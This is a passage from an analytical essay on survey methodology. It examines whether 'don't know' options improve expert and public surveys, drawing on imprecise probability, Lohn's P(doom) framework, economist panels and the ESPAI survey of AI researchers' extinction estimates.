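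These prices must follow the ordinary rules of probability, or the person can lose money whatever happens. Suppose the same person would trade the first ticket at $30 and the opposite ticket, which pays $100 if it does not arrive by then, at $60. An opponent can buy both tickets for $90 and is certain to collect $100. The person avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $100. On this account, "don't know" is never a complete answer. Even someone who claims to have no idea would buy the first ticket for $1 and sell it for $99, so they must have a price somewhere in between.

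Critics reject the assumption that one price serves for both buying and selling. A cautious researcher might pay up to $10 for the ticket but sell it only for $40 or more. No opponent can exploit this researcher, who loses nothing by refusing to trade at prices in between. In 1991, the statistician Peter Walley built a theory of imprecise probability on such pairs of prices. In his theory, the researcher's probability is the range from 10% to 40%, and the width of the range reflects how little they know.

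Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that a single probability cannot explain some common choices. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which makes sense only if they expect fewer than 30 black balls. But many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if they expect more than 30. In both cases, they are avoiding the bet whose odds they don't know.

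Followers of de Finetti consider it a mistake to hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one, while defenders of imprecise probability consider it sensible caution. A survey team doesn't have to settle who is right. If respondents do hold ranges, a question that accepts only one number makes them report more precision than their beliefs have. De Finetti's account, which defines probabilities by the bets a person would accept, is also hard to apply to the extinction question, because a winning bet on extinction could never be paid out.

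### A die with three hidden sides

Lohn (2026) applies the case against single numbers to AI in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. If someone asks how certain you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, because you know of only one side with a star. If they ask for the probability of a star, you might say 1/3, because a star is on one of the three sides you have seen. If they ask how plausible a star is, you might say 4/6, because up to four sides could have a star.

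Lohn calls the 1/6 "Belief" and the 4/6 "Plausibility." Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it from 1. The gap between them is ignorance. If you could see all six sides, the gap would close and all three answers would be the same.

The 1/3 answer also depends on assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Someone who gives each hidden side a 50% chance of having a star would expect 2.5 stars on the die and answer about 42%. The other two answers don't depend on this assumption.

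Lohn describes an expert's view of AI catastrophe with three shares that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The probability is then

p = C / (C + N)

An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might assign a share of 0.25 to belief that it will happen, 0.75 to disbelief and 0 to uncertainty. This expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks catastrophe is unlikely. Another might assign 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which also give 25%, but has almost no evidence either way and cannot rule catastrophe out. A survey that asks only for a probability records the same answer from both.

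Lohn applies this to a study in which a group worried about AI gave a 25% chance of extinction by 2100 and a group of sceptics gave 0.1%. In principle, the two groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only over the evidence against it and how much remains unknown. Lohn doesn't think this happened, because the groups gave different reasons. The worried group pointed to cases of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics argued that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

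For a single bet on the next roll, you need only one number, as a follower of de Finetti could point out, and the hidden sides matter only through their effect on it. But if you could pay to see the hidden sides before betting, you would want to know how much that number might change. Policymakers often face this second kind of choice, for example when they decide whether to fund research or require tests before they regulate.

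Lohn advises surveyors to keep asking for probabilities but to add two questions, one on the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and one on the strength of the evidence against it. Lohn had not seen anyone apply Belief and Plausibility to AI risk, and concedes that experts may estimate these measures less accurately than probabilities, which they have practised more.

### How many people give a range

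Respondents can also express doubt by giving a range instead of a single number. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari tried this in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2019), using the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans aged 50 and over. In 2016, interviewers asked people who had never had a dementia diagnosis for the percent chance that they would develop it. They then asked whether the number was exact or rounded. People who had rounded could give a more exact number or a range, such as "between 30 and 40 percent". Interviewers also invited a range from people who kept answering "don't know" and explained that they were uncertain about the chances.

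Of the 1,255 people in the analysis, 46.5% gave a range, 49.2% gave a single number, and about 4% did not answer enough of the questions to be classified. Half of the ranges were at least 20 points wide, and at least one in ten was 80 points or wider, which is close to saying "don't know". People who had first said 50% were hardly more likely than others to give a range.

The follow-up questions explicitly allowed rounding and ranges, which may have encouraged some people with a firm number in mind to round it or give a range. But a sizeable share of those who gave a range chose one that did not contain their own first answer. Their first number was not even a rough summary of what they said after a little more thought. People who settled on a very small number also tended to have given a larger one at first.

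These respondents were older members of the public answering a question about their own health, so any lesson for AI researchers is tentative. But more educated people were more likely to give a range, which suggests that many researchers would too. If researchers also overstate small probabilities at first, some who answered 5% on the ESPAI extinction question may believe the probability is 1% or 2%. Asking for a range does not remove non-attitudes, because a person with no view can make up two numbers.

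### Three points on a curve

Three points, like those in ESPAI's date questions, can describe a whole distribution for a date or a quantity. Suppose a researcher gives high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2120. The 90% date is 70 years after the 50% date, while the 10% date is only 15 years before it, so this researcher considers a very long delay quite possible.

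Economic forecasters use the same method. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) charts macroeconomists' median forecast of American output alongside their average 10th and 90th percentiles, because the median alone doesn't show how spread out or lopsided the forecasts are.

Three points give little information about the shape of the curve between and beyond them, so analysts have to fill it in. Lohn objects that such distributions impose a structure the evidence rarely justifies. The method also doesn't suit the extinction question, because a yes-or-no event has only one probability. Respondents can express doubt about that probability with a range or a confidence rating.

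### Economists who may answer "uncertain"

A confidence rating records how sure people say they are of the answer they have just given. The Clark Center for Global Markets at the University of Chicago collects these ratings from its panels of economists. According to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*, the panels have more than 80 members in the United States and Europe. Panellists respond to a statement with one of four levels of agreement or disagreement, "uncertain" or "no opinion". They also rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The centre publishes one chart that counts all responses equally and another that weights them by confidence.

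Weighting answers by confidence can change the result a lot. Suppose six economists choose "uncertain" with a confidence of 3 and four disagree with a confidence of 8. Without weighting, 60% of the answers are "uncertain." With weighting, "uncertain" gets 18 of the 50 points of confidence, or 36%.

In May 2026 the Clark Center asked its American panel whether the use of AI over the next ten years would substantially increase unemployment rates in advanced countries. Four of the 45 economists did not answer. *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* reports only the results weighted by confidence, in which almost two-thirds were uncertain, 9% agreed, 23% disagreed and 2% strongly disagreed. The unweighted share of "uncertain" answers was probably higher if the economists who gave them were less confident than the rest. In an analysis of 7,024 earlier votes, pstblog (2016) found that panellists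 seemed more confident when they strongly agreed or strongly disagreed.

Many economists also chose "uncertain" in other polls on AI. In the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, 47% of the American panel and 50% of the European panel (both weighted) were uncertain whether AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person. In the center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, 61% of a panel of finance experts were uncertain whether an AI productivity boom would cut the stock market value of firms with many white-collar employees.

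The economists' comments show that "uncertain" often comes from someone who has thought about the subject. Daron Acemoglu of MIT was uncertain whether AI would reduce the earnings of many high-skilled workers because he found the evidence outside coding "scant", Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026), Campbell Harvey of Duke University also answered "uncertain" about the risks of AI suppliers financing their own customers. He saw a resemblance to the telecoms boom of 1999 but noted that Nvidia, the leading AI chip maker, has far stronger finances than the suppliers of that time. A single don't-know option would have grouped both men with people who had never considered the question.

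The format still doesn't show exactly how sure panellists are, because they decide for themselves how sure they must be to agree. Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute agreed with the statement on growth and commented that he put the chance of productivity growth rising by 0.5% or more above one half. Another economist with the same view might have chosen "uncertain".

### Combining ranges from many people

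Ranges are harder to combine than single numbers. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each view is ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, and their combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%. If they are instead 85% and 80% certain that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. The result can vary about tenfold depending on what the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80%, which is a good reason to ask them.

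These rules also assume that each expert brings independent evidence. By the first calculation, 100 experts who were each 15% certain would have a combined Belief of more than 99.99%. That is absurd for AI researchers, who read many of the same papers. Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging for experts who judge the same evidence, and concedes that having to choose among methods that give such varied results is a serious shortcoming.

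A survey report doesn't need any of these rules. Suppose five researchers put the chance of extinction at 0–2%, 1–10%, 5–20%, 5–40% and 20–60%. The median of the lower ends is 5% and the median of the upper ends is 20%, so the group's median must lie between those two figures, whichever number each researcher would choose within their range. The interval is wide because the researchers are unsure. The same reasoning gives bounds on a result when some answers are missing.

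Averaging the ends of forecasters' ranges can be misleading. If one economist expects growth of 0.5–1.5% and another expects 2.5–3.5%, the average range is 1.5–2.5%, which neither of them considers likely. The width of the average range shows how unsure the typical forecaster is, but not how much the forecasters disagree.

### Doubt or temperament

Some people may be confident about everything. If a bold expert rates their confidence in every answer as 9 and a cautious expert with the same knowledge rates theirs as 5, weighting by confidence gives the bold expert almost twice the influence.

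Studies of the Clark Center panels support part of this worry. Sievertsen and Smith's *Male and Female Voices in Economics* found that women made up 21% of a panel but gave 19% of the opinions and only 14% of the strong ones. Men were more confident than women even in areas where both were experts. Sarsons and Xu's *Confidence Men?* (2021) found that women in top American economics departments were less confident than men, but mainly on questions outside their field. The evidence for a general difference between men and women is weaker. *Men are from Mars and Women Too*, a meta-analysis of overconfidence experiments, could not rule out that there is no difference.

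Women rated their confidence only slightly lower than men did. Sarsons and Xu, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The gender confidence gap in economics* (2021), put the gap at 0.221 points, or 4% of the average rating. If answers were weighted by confidence, a gap of that size would cut women's share of the total weight to about 20% on a panel that is 21% women. The difference in the answers women chose was larger. They were 7.3 percentage points less likely to agree or disagree strongly, and strong answers made up only 19.8% of the total.

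The ratings also reflect knowledge. Sarsons and Xu found that both men and women were less confident outside their own fields, which temperament alone would not produce. The panel's use of "uncertain" also varied by question in the May 2026 poll, where almost two-thirds chose it on unemployment but 36% chose it on the earnings of high-skilled workers. On a third question, 69% agreed or strongly agreed that AI would make the returns to education more uncertain. The same economists answered these questions on the same day, so temperament cannot explain the difference.

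Survey teams can remove some of the effect of temperament by comparing each rating with the same person's other ratings. An AI researcher who rates their confidence at 8 on hardware costs and 3 on extinction is less sure about extinction in particular, whereas a lone 3 could reflect general caution. This comparison requires ratings on several questions, which lengthens the survey and may increase satisficing. Lohn's preferred wording could also help, because experts rate how strong the evidence is instead of how certain they feel.

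## What online experiments find when the option is added

Survey methodologists have also tested the don't-know option on web forms, the usual format for surveys of AI researchers, but their respondents were students and members of the general public. Elkjær and Wlezien ran the most complete test, looking for results that the rival theories predict differently.

### Where the theories disagree

Elkjær and Wlezien recruited 4,810 American adults in late 2022 through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take surveys. The sample matched the adult population on age, gender and ethnicity. Respondents chose "support" or "oppose" on eight issues: abortion, border security, infrastructure, the minimum wage, COVID vaccine mandates, transgender people serving in the military, a cut in capital gains tax, and the estate tax, a federal tax on wealth people leave when they die.

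Only a random half of respondents saw "don't know" below the two answers. The survey team told everyone beforehand that they could skip any question. People who chose one of the two answers then rated how sure they were, from "not sure at all" to "extremely sure". Five factual questions at the end measured respondents' knowledge of politics.

Both theories predict that more people will decline to answer when the option is on the form, especially if they know little or the question is hard, so a rise in "don't know" answers doesn't show which theory is right. They make different predictions about the people who still take a side. If the option mostly attracts satisficers, the balance between support and opposition should stay the same, because satisficers' views should resemble everyone else's. If it mostly removes people who would have guessed, the balance should move away from 50%, most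 of all among those who know little about politics, and the remaining respondents should be surer of their answers.

Elkjær and Wlezien expected the second pattern and registered their predictions before running the survey. They also allowed for Zaller and Feldman's account, under which the balance could move in either direction.

### A skip button does not replace the option

The half of respondents without a don't-know option left 10 of 19,240 answers blank (0.05%). The other half ticked "don't know" or skipped 2,868 of 19,240 times (15%). That share was about 6% on the minimum wage, 20% on capital gains tax and 38.5% on the estate tax. Unless everyone in the first half had a view on all eight issues, people without a view answered instead of using the skip button.

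Later in the survey, Elkjær and Wlezien repeated three of the questions and switched the formats, so that people who had seen the "don't know" option no longer had it. One respondent, who had first answered "don't know" about the estate tax, complained of having learned nothing about it in the few pages since and wanted the new answer treated as "forced and therefore invalid".

Van de Maat found the same gap with a different kind of sample. In February 2012, 5,728 members of the LISS panel, an online panel drawn at random from the Dutch population, answered 14 political questions in one of four formats. Non-answers made up 14% of responses when the form listed "don't know" and 16% when the question wording also mentioned it. They made up 1% when people could skip questions but had no "don't know" option, even though the introduction told them they could skip. The fourth format required an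 answer to every question. On whether the United Nations has too little power, 35% ticked "don't know" when the form listed it, but only 4% skipped the question when it did not.

Van de Maat ran a larger experiment in autumn 2011 with 29,333 members of the opinion panel of EenVandaag, a Dutch television news programme. They had signed up to give their views on current affairs, and most were men. Non-answers made up 8% of the total with a don't-know option and 1% with only a skip button. Some groups first received a filter question, either "Do you have an opinion on this or not" or the more demanding "have you already heard or read enough about it to have an opinion". The filters removed 5–6% of answers on average, whereas earlier studies had typically reported about 20%. The stricter wording removed about one percentage point more than the milder one.

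Some respondents do skip questions when they have no "don't know" option. Wetzelhütter (2020), in *Scale-sensitive response behavior!?*, surveyed students at an Austrian university about their satisfaction with the student union and their say in university decisions. Offering "don't know" beside a middle answer cut the share of skipped questions by six to ten percentage points, so many students must have been leaving blanks without it. The students were invited by email, and only 7% of the 17,491 invited finished the survey. Regular panel members may be more used to completing every question. AI researchers also answer one-off invitations, and their average skip rate of 4% in ESPAI is higher than the rates in the American and Dutch panels.

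Some methodologists would improve the skip button instead of adding a "don't know" option. De Leeuw, Hox and Boevé tested this on an online panel in *Handling Do-Not-Know Answers* (2016). They got the fewest missing answers by leaving "don't know" off the form, letting people skip, and following each skip with a polite request for an answer. This is a good method only if the people who skip have views on the question.

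### Support can fall while the balance holds

Adding a "don't know" option cut average support for Elkjær and Wlezien's eight policies from 67.3% to 58.8% of everyone asked. But among people who took a side, support rose by about one point.

The two results are consistent because the option drew people from both sides. Out of every 100 people, supporters fell from about 67 to 59 and opponents from about 33 to 26, while the other 15 declined to answer. Supporters were therefore 69% of the 85 who answered. This calculation puts the rise closer to two points because it gives less weight to questions that many people declined. Elkjær and Wlezien estimated a rise of one point by comparing the two halves question by question.

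A shift of one point or more would appear about one time in eight even if the option had no effect, so the result is not statistically significant. The largest shift on a single question was three points, on vaccine mandates. That shift was statistically significant on its own, but with eight questions there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will pass the test by luck. On both tax questions, the balance moved slightly in the opposite direction from what Elkjær and Wlezien's theory predicts. They describe their support for a shift in overall opinion as weak, and these results fit satisficing theory better.

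The fall in support matters more than the steady balance to a reader who wants to know whether most people back a policy. Offering a "don't know" option removed the majority on three of the eight questions. Most people wanted to abolish the estate tax without the option, but "don't know" was the most common response when it was offered.

Van de Maat's experiments gave the same two results. The answer format barely affected the outcome among people who took a side, and majorities changed only when opinion was almost evenly split. When van de Maat also counted non-answers, six of the 2012 survey's ten questions asking for a plain verdict no longer had a majority answer if the form listed "don't know". When everyone had to answer, 51% agreed that the United Nations had too little power, but "don't know" was the most common response in both groups that saw the option.

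A few of the 2011 questions asked for forecasts, as AI surveys do. One asked whether the PVV, a far-right party whose votes kept a minority government in office, would withdraw its support if ministers had to cut another 5 billion euros. In every format, 60–65% of those who answered said it would not. Of everyone asked, at least 57% said no when there was no don't-know option, compared with 48–50% when there was one. The government fell the next year after long talks about budget cuts.

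When offered the option, 18% of respondents ticked "don't know" on this forecast, and 23% did so on whether Libya would become a normal democracy. Without the option, only 2% skipped either question. Just 6% ticked "don't know" when asked how long the government would last, so people do not find every forecast equally hard.

### Mild answers go first

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran similar experiments on online panels in the United States and Australia. In one, it asked Americans how much confidence they had in several foreign leaders, and offered half of them the answer "Never heard of this person". Without that option, 34% said they had some confidence in India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and 42% said not too much. With it, these shares were 14 and 17 points lower. The shares who had a lot of confidence or none at all were about the same.

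The two mild answers kept almost the same ratio, 34 to 42 before the option was added and 20 to 25 after, but strong opinions made up a much larger share of the opinions that remained. A survey without the option can therefore make the public look more moderate than the people who have heard of the subject are. In Australia, the share who rated Chinese universities as average fell from 47% to 33% when "not sure" was available, and the other ratings changed little.

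Pew's researchers concluded that the option lets people report their opinions more precisely online, and said they were inclined to offer it in future. The results favour the non-attitude account, since people who have never heard of Modi can't have a view of him. Satisficing could also explain some of the change in answers to the Chinese questions, because "average" and "not sure" are both easy answers.

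Adding a don't-know option also reduces middle answers on scales with a numbered midpoint. On van de Maat's seven-point scale about income differences, 28–30% of people chose the middle without a don't-know option and 20–21% with one. Students in Wetzelhütter's study chose the middle answer on 7 of 20 questions without the option and on 4 with it. The reduction was larger among students who had not voted in student elections, who probably knew less about the subject. Adding a middle answer, by contrast, hardly changed how often students ticked "don't know".

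In the 2008 British interviews, by contrast, people chose the middle answer as often with "don't know" on the card as without it. People have less reason to save face on a web form than with an interviewer.

### The least informed change most

The results fit Elkjær and Wlezien's theory better when they divided respondents by political knowledge. They put the 18% who got at most one factual question right in a low-information group and the 36% who got at least four right in a high-information group. The remaining 46% fell in between.

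On infrastructure, where Congress had recently passed a large spending bill, the "don't know" option raised support by 5.6 points among the least informed and 2.6 points in the middle group, and lowered it by 0.7 points among the best informed. Only the change among the least informed was statistically significant. This is the pattern to expect if people who know little are guessing.

The effect was largest for the estate tax question. Without a "don't know" option, the least informed respondents split almost evenly between keeping and abolishing the tax. With the option, 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep it, a shift of about 10 points. This estimate is rough because 56% of the least informed ticked "don't know", leaving fewer than 200 who took a side.

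Adding a "don't know" option hardly changed overall opinion on the estate tax, probably because two effects offset each other. Among the least informed, those who still took a side leaned more strongly towards abolition. But they gave a smaller share of the remaining answers, so the best informed, who were more in favour of keeping the tax, counted for more.

The least informed respondents also moved in the expected direction on abortion (7.2 points), transgender military service (5 points) and the minimum wage (3 points), but only the abortion shift was statistically significant. The shifts on infrastructure and the estate tax were also significant, for a total of three in eight questions, which is more than chance would usually produce.

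The prediction failed on capital gains tax, border security and vaccine mandates. The vaccine result is a problem for the theory because the overall balance moved significantly only on that question. If the least informed did not cause that shift, people who knew more must have. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that on these three questions the least informed may have been satisficing or answering from whatever considerations came to mind.

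The question format also changed the gap in support between the least and best informed respondents, by more than five points on four questions. On infrastructure and abortion, it changed which group was more supportive.

### How many were guessing

Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that, when a survey had no "don't know" option, 37% of the people who would have chosen it guessed at random and the other 63% had a preference. The guessing formula gives roughly the same figure. If 68% of people with a view support a policy, each guesser per 100 respondents moves the result 0.18 points towards 50%. A one-point shift then implies between five and six guessers per 100 respondents, or about 37% of the 15 who would have chosen "don't know".

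The estimate partly supports both camps, but it is much less certain than it looks. Because the one-point shift is not statistically significant, the data are also consistent with none of these people having guessed, or with most of them having done so. The calculation assumes that guessers split evenly and that satisficers hold the same views as people who took a side. The second assumption is wrong if people say "don't know" to hide unpopular opinions, as Berinsky suspected.

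Among the least informed respondents, an estimated 22.5% would have ticked "don't know" if offered it, and 73% of those were guessing, or about 16 guessers per 100 people. Among the best informed, an estimated 10.7% would have ticked it, but only 4% of those were guessing, or fewer than one person in 200. For well-informed people, the option would therefore mostly remove real opinions, as satisficing theory predicts.

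Wetzelhütter's results suggest that people without a view may not guess evenly between positive and negative answers. She expected students to lean towards positive answers if they couldn't say "don't know". She found no such shift on questions about support from the student union or students' say in decisions, but she did find one on 13 questions about the union's own work. Without the option, 51.1% of students who took a side on those questions were somewhat satisfied and 23.1% were somewhat dissatisfied. With it, the shares were 40.6% and 30.8%.

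Here the answers were more lopsided without the "don't know" option, whereas random guessing should have pulled them towards an even split. Students who knew little about the union's work seem to have given it mild approval. Wetzelhütter counts her prediction as refuted because it failed on the other two sets of questions, and concludes that many students could form an opinion if they had to. She still advises against leaving the option out when many respondents are inexperienced.

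### Are the remaining answers better?

People who took a side were on average 0.2 standard deviations surer of their answers when "don't know" was available. The increase was 0.07 on the minimum wage and 0.6 on the estate tax, where the average rating rose from 3.0 to 3.39 on the four-point scale. The average could rise without anyone becoming surer, because unsure people could now choose "don't know" instead of taking a side.

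The result is weaker evidence for Elkjær and Wlezien's theory than they take it to be. They reason that satisficing theory gives no obvious reason for confidence to change. But people who tick "don't know" to avoid effort probably do so most on questions where their views are vague, and they would also have rated themselves less sure.

Their confidence ratings also bear on the proposal to ask everyone for an answer and how sure they are of it. On the estate tax, 79% of those who took a side said they were fairly or extremely sure, although 38.5% ticked "don't know" when they could. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some people must have claimed to be sure of an answer they would not have given if "don't know" had been an option. A confidence rating would not have identified these people, so it can't fully replace the option.

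Van de Maat timed respondents to test for satisficing, since surveys that offer "don't know" should take less time if people use it as a shortcut. Instead, the 14 questions took an average of 181 seconds when everyone had to answer, 186 when the form listed "don't know" and 196 when the question wording mentioned it too. Van de Maat concludes that people choose the option after careful thought. But only the last format took significantly longer, and its questions had more words to read. The averages also cover all respondents, so they don't show how long people took when they ticked "don't know".

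Factual questions offer a more direct check because the survey team knows the right answers. Ghassim's *How Explicit “I Don’t Know” Options Affect Survey Responses* reports 2021 experiments with more than 32,000 people in ten countries. Offering the option reduced correct answers as a share of all responses, but raised them as a share of responses other than “I don’t know”. Removing lucky guesses would produce both changes, whereas removing people at random would have left the second share unchanged. Ghassim accepts that the option causes some satisficing (choosing it to save effort), but finds that its likely benefits grow as questions become more demanding.

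### Which questions need it

Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that whether to offer a "don't know" option should depend on the subject. On prominent issues, where most people have a view, they would usually leave it out, because it mainly shrinks the sample and makes the results less precise. On obscure issues, they see a trade-off between that loss of precision and the distortion that guesses cause.

Applying this advice to AI researchers requires judging which survey questions are obscure to them. None of these experiments tested AI researchers, and Elkjær and Wlezien's best-informed group had shown general political knowledge, not expertise in taxation. Only 6% or 7% of these well-informed Americans ticked "don't know" on the minimum wage, but 28% did on the estate tax. Similarly, an AI researcher who can confidently predict next year's coding benchmarks may have no answer to a question about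 human extinction.

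## What surveys of AI researchers show when the option is present or absent

The evidence on AI researchers is indirect. ESPAI has no don't-know option, while *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) included one on some questions. Neither survey gave the option to a random half of its respondents, and the two covered different subjects, so any gap between their results could have other causes. ESPAI's 2023 answers are too old to serve as current forecasts, but they still show how researchers answer without a don't-know option.

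### What a researcher with no view could do

The ESPAI form encourages guessing. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the questionnaire for the previous round, warns on its opening page that many questions "involve substantial uncertainties" and asks respondents for their "current best guesses". AI Impacts describes the 2023 questions as nearly identical. An image-compression researcher who writes 5% without ever having thought about extinction may therefore be doing what the survey team asked. The answer would be a non-attitude, but the researcher would not necessarily be satisficing, since they may have tried hard to answer well.

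A researcher who did not want to guess could leave the answer blank. On the 2022 form, most groups of questions also ended with two optional text boxes, one for how the respondent had interpreted the question and one for the considerations behind the answer. In 2023, only a random subset of respondents got similar open questions. Someone could write "I have no idea" in these comments, but this would not change any published percentage.

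The question respondents could not skip was how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity. The 2022 version showed five boxes, each starting at zero, for probabilities that had to add up to 100%. A researcher with no view could only make up five numbers or close the survey.

Grace reports that around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and that they could see at most three pages before they had to give an answer. Since 2,778 people answered at least one question, roughly 490 must have looked and left. ESPAI's high answer rate does not count them, because they never became respondents. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined after reading the questions, according to Scientific American.

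Grace has calculated that the median risk would stay at 5% even if the people who dropped out partway or skipped the question were the least concerned. On the compulsory question, 2,704 people answered and 57.8% of them put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome, so about 1,140 gave a lower figure. If the 490 people who left at the start would all have answered below 5% too, the median of the enlarged group would be about the 1,107th lowest of the real answers, which is just under 5%. With fewer than about 420 such leavers, the median would stay at 5%.

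This is an extreme assumption, since many people who close a survey are just busy. Grace also points out that extinction first appears on the third page, probably after many of them had left. But the calculation shows why a low skip rate isn't enough to determine how much the missing opinions matter, because researchers who dislike a question or have nothing to say about it may leave the survey without being counted as skipping it.

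### What the blanks look like

According to Grace, the ordinary question with the lowest answer rate in the 2023 ESPAI was about how many years it would take until the occupation "AI researcher" could be fully automated. The rate was 90%, against an average of 96%. This is odd if people skip questions because they lack knowledge, since the respondents know that job better than any other on the list.

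Effort may be a better explanation for the blanks. On the 2022 form, AI researcher came last in a grid of four occupations, after truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson, and each needed three dates. Respondents had already faced nine boxes when they reached it, and they had six more dates to give afterwards, for an occupation of their own choosing and for all occupations together. They might equally have found it unpleasant to put a date on the end of their own profession, and a blank is consistent with all of these explanations.

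Other respondents may skip a question because of an opinion they hold. ESPAI gave some respondents a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI system may do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. It then asked whether this was an important problem, how valuable it was to work on and how hard it was. AI Impacts lists 1,321 answers on value but 1,274 on difficulty. About 66 people had said that the problem was not a real one, which is a good reason not to rate its difficulty. "Don't know" would also have been the wrong label for anyone who skipped the difficulty question for that reason.

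Readers can also infer "don't know" answers where there are none. On whether users in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices, AI Impacts reports that 5% of 912 respondents answered "very unlikely", 35% "unlikely", 20% "even odds", 15% "likely" and 5% "very likely". These shares add up to only 80%, and the missing 20% could be mistaken for people without a view. But Grace and colleagues report that the median answer was "unlikely", which is impossible if only 40% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Most of the missing 20% must therefore belong at the pessimistic end, most likely because 25% was misprinted as 5%.

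### Traces of guessing

Some researchers gave inconsistent answers when they were confused or had little to go on. Grace and colleagues found 196 people, about 7% of respondents, whose probabilities fell over time on at least one question. For example, someone might have given a milestone a 40% chance of being reached within 10 years but a 30% chance within 20, even though the 20 years include the first 10. The analysts removed these answers, but their check would not have caught a respondent who invented three numbers in rising order.

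ESPAI also asked how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade if an input such as funding or researcher effort had been half as large. Grace and colleagues saw many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspect that some people misunderstood the question. An answer of 100% would mean that halving one input wiped out all progress. The form included a worked example but no option for people who didn't understand the question.

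The answers to the extinction question itself are more worrying. One variant asked only about a catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI. That is one way AI advances could cause the catastrophe, so its probability cannot be higher than the total. Yet the median was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general, and the means were 19.4% and 16.2%. Different random groups answered the two versions, so the gap comes from the wording. The 2022 round had the same two medians.

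People with settled estimates should not produce this result. It fits Zaller and Feldman's account, in which people build an answer from whatever the question brings to mind, and a phrase about losing control brings frightening scenarios to mind. Alternatively, some respondents may have read the question as asking how likely a catastrophe is if people do lose control, and that probability could reasonably be higher.

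Grace uses the three versions of the question to check the headline figure. The results support the claim that the median researcher gives at least 5%, whichever version AI Impacts asks, but a difference between 5% and 10% is not evidence that researchers' beliefs differ.

### Two readings of the 5% median

The answers of researchers who had barely considered the subject are the best clue to what a don't-know option might have removed. Their median answer was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Grace reports that few respondents were at the other extreme, with only 10.3% saying that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.

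The 5% may reflect a judgement that AI researchers share and can reach quickly. On this reading, they know that AI is powerful and that nobody fully understands it, and they have heard no convincing proof that it is safe, so they give a small chance that is clearly above zero. Answers to the compulsory question offer some support. The median answers were 10% for extremely good, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 15% for bad and 5% for extremely bad, whereas respondents with no idea how to divide 100% among the five outcomes could have put 20% on each. The typical researcher distinguished between the outcomes and leaned towards the good ones.

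A weakness of this evidence is that people who want to look sensible without thinking hard tend to put most of the weight in the middle of a list and a little at each end. This habit would produce much the same pattern, apart from the lean towards good outcomes.

Experience in the field makes only a modest difference to how researchers rate the risk. AI Impacts reports that 59% of researchers with more than 1,000 citations put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 57.8% of all respondents and 48% of those who had spent 20 or more years in their current field. But citations and years measure knowledge of AI, and a much-cited expert on computer vision may have thought no more about extinction than a new doctoral student.

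The answers as a whole also varied too widely to be called "shared." On the general extinction question, the median was 5% and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points, so the top quarter began somewhere between 19% and 24%.

Respondents may instead choose 5% because it is small, round and seems a respectable estimate for a disaster they can't rule out. If most people choose from a short list such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the median can only jump between those values, and moderate changes in opinion will not show. For both extinction questions that AI Impacts asked in 2022 and repeated in 2023, the median and spread did not change. Over the same period, the combined forecast for when high-level machine intelligence will arrive moved 13 years earlier. Researchers may have decided that faster progress doesn't change the danger, or they may have been choosing from the same short list.

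A study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues discuss, shows that a convenient number can be far from a considered one. It asked college graduates from the general public about existential risk from AI in different ways. Those who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those asked another way. AI researchers may be less affected because of their mathematical training.

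Grace replies that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Grace adds that the effect has appeared only once, and that if it were common, people who had met such comparisons while thinking about AI risk would often cut their estimates sharply. In ESPAI, respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. The rounding argument is a good answer for people who have a tiny probability in mind, but it doesn't apply to those who haven't formed a probability at all.

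The matching medians don't show which reading is correct. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers hold considered views, half of them below 5% and half above, and the other 40 guess. If the guesses also fall evenly on both sides of 5%, the median is about 5% with or without the guessers.

The individual answers, which AI Impacts has released in anonymised form, would be more informative. If people who had thought little about the subject clustered at 5%, 10% and 50%, while those who had thought a lot also gave figures such as 3% or 15%, that would support the convenient-number reading. If both groups' answers were spread in the same way, a shared judgement would look more likely, although people who have thought hard also like round numbers.

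### A survey that offered "I don't know"

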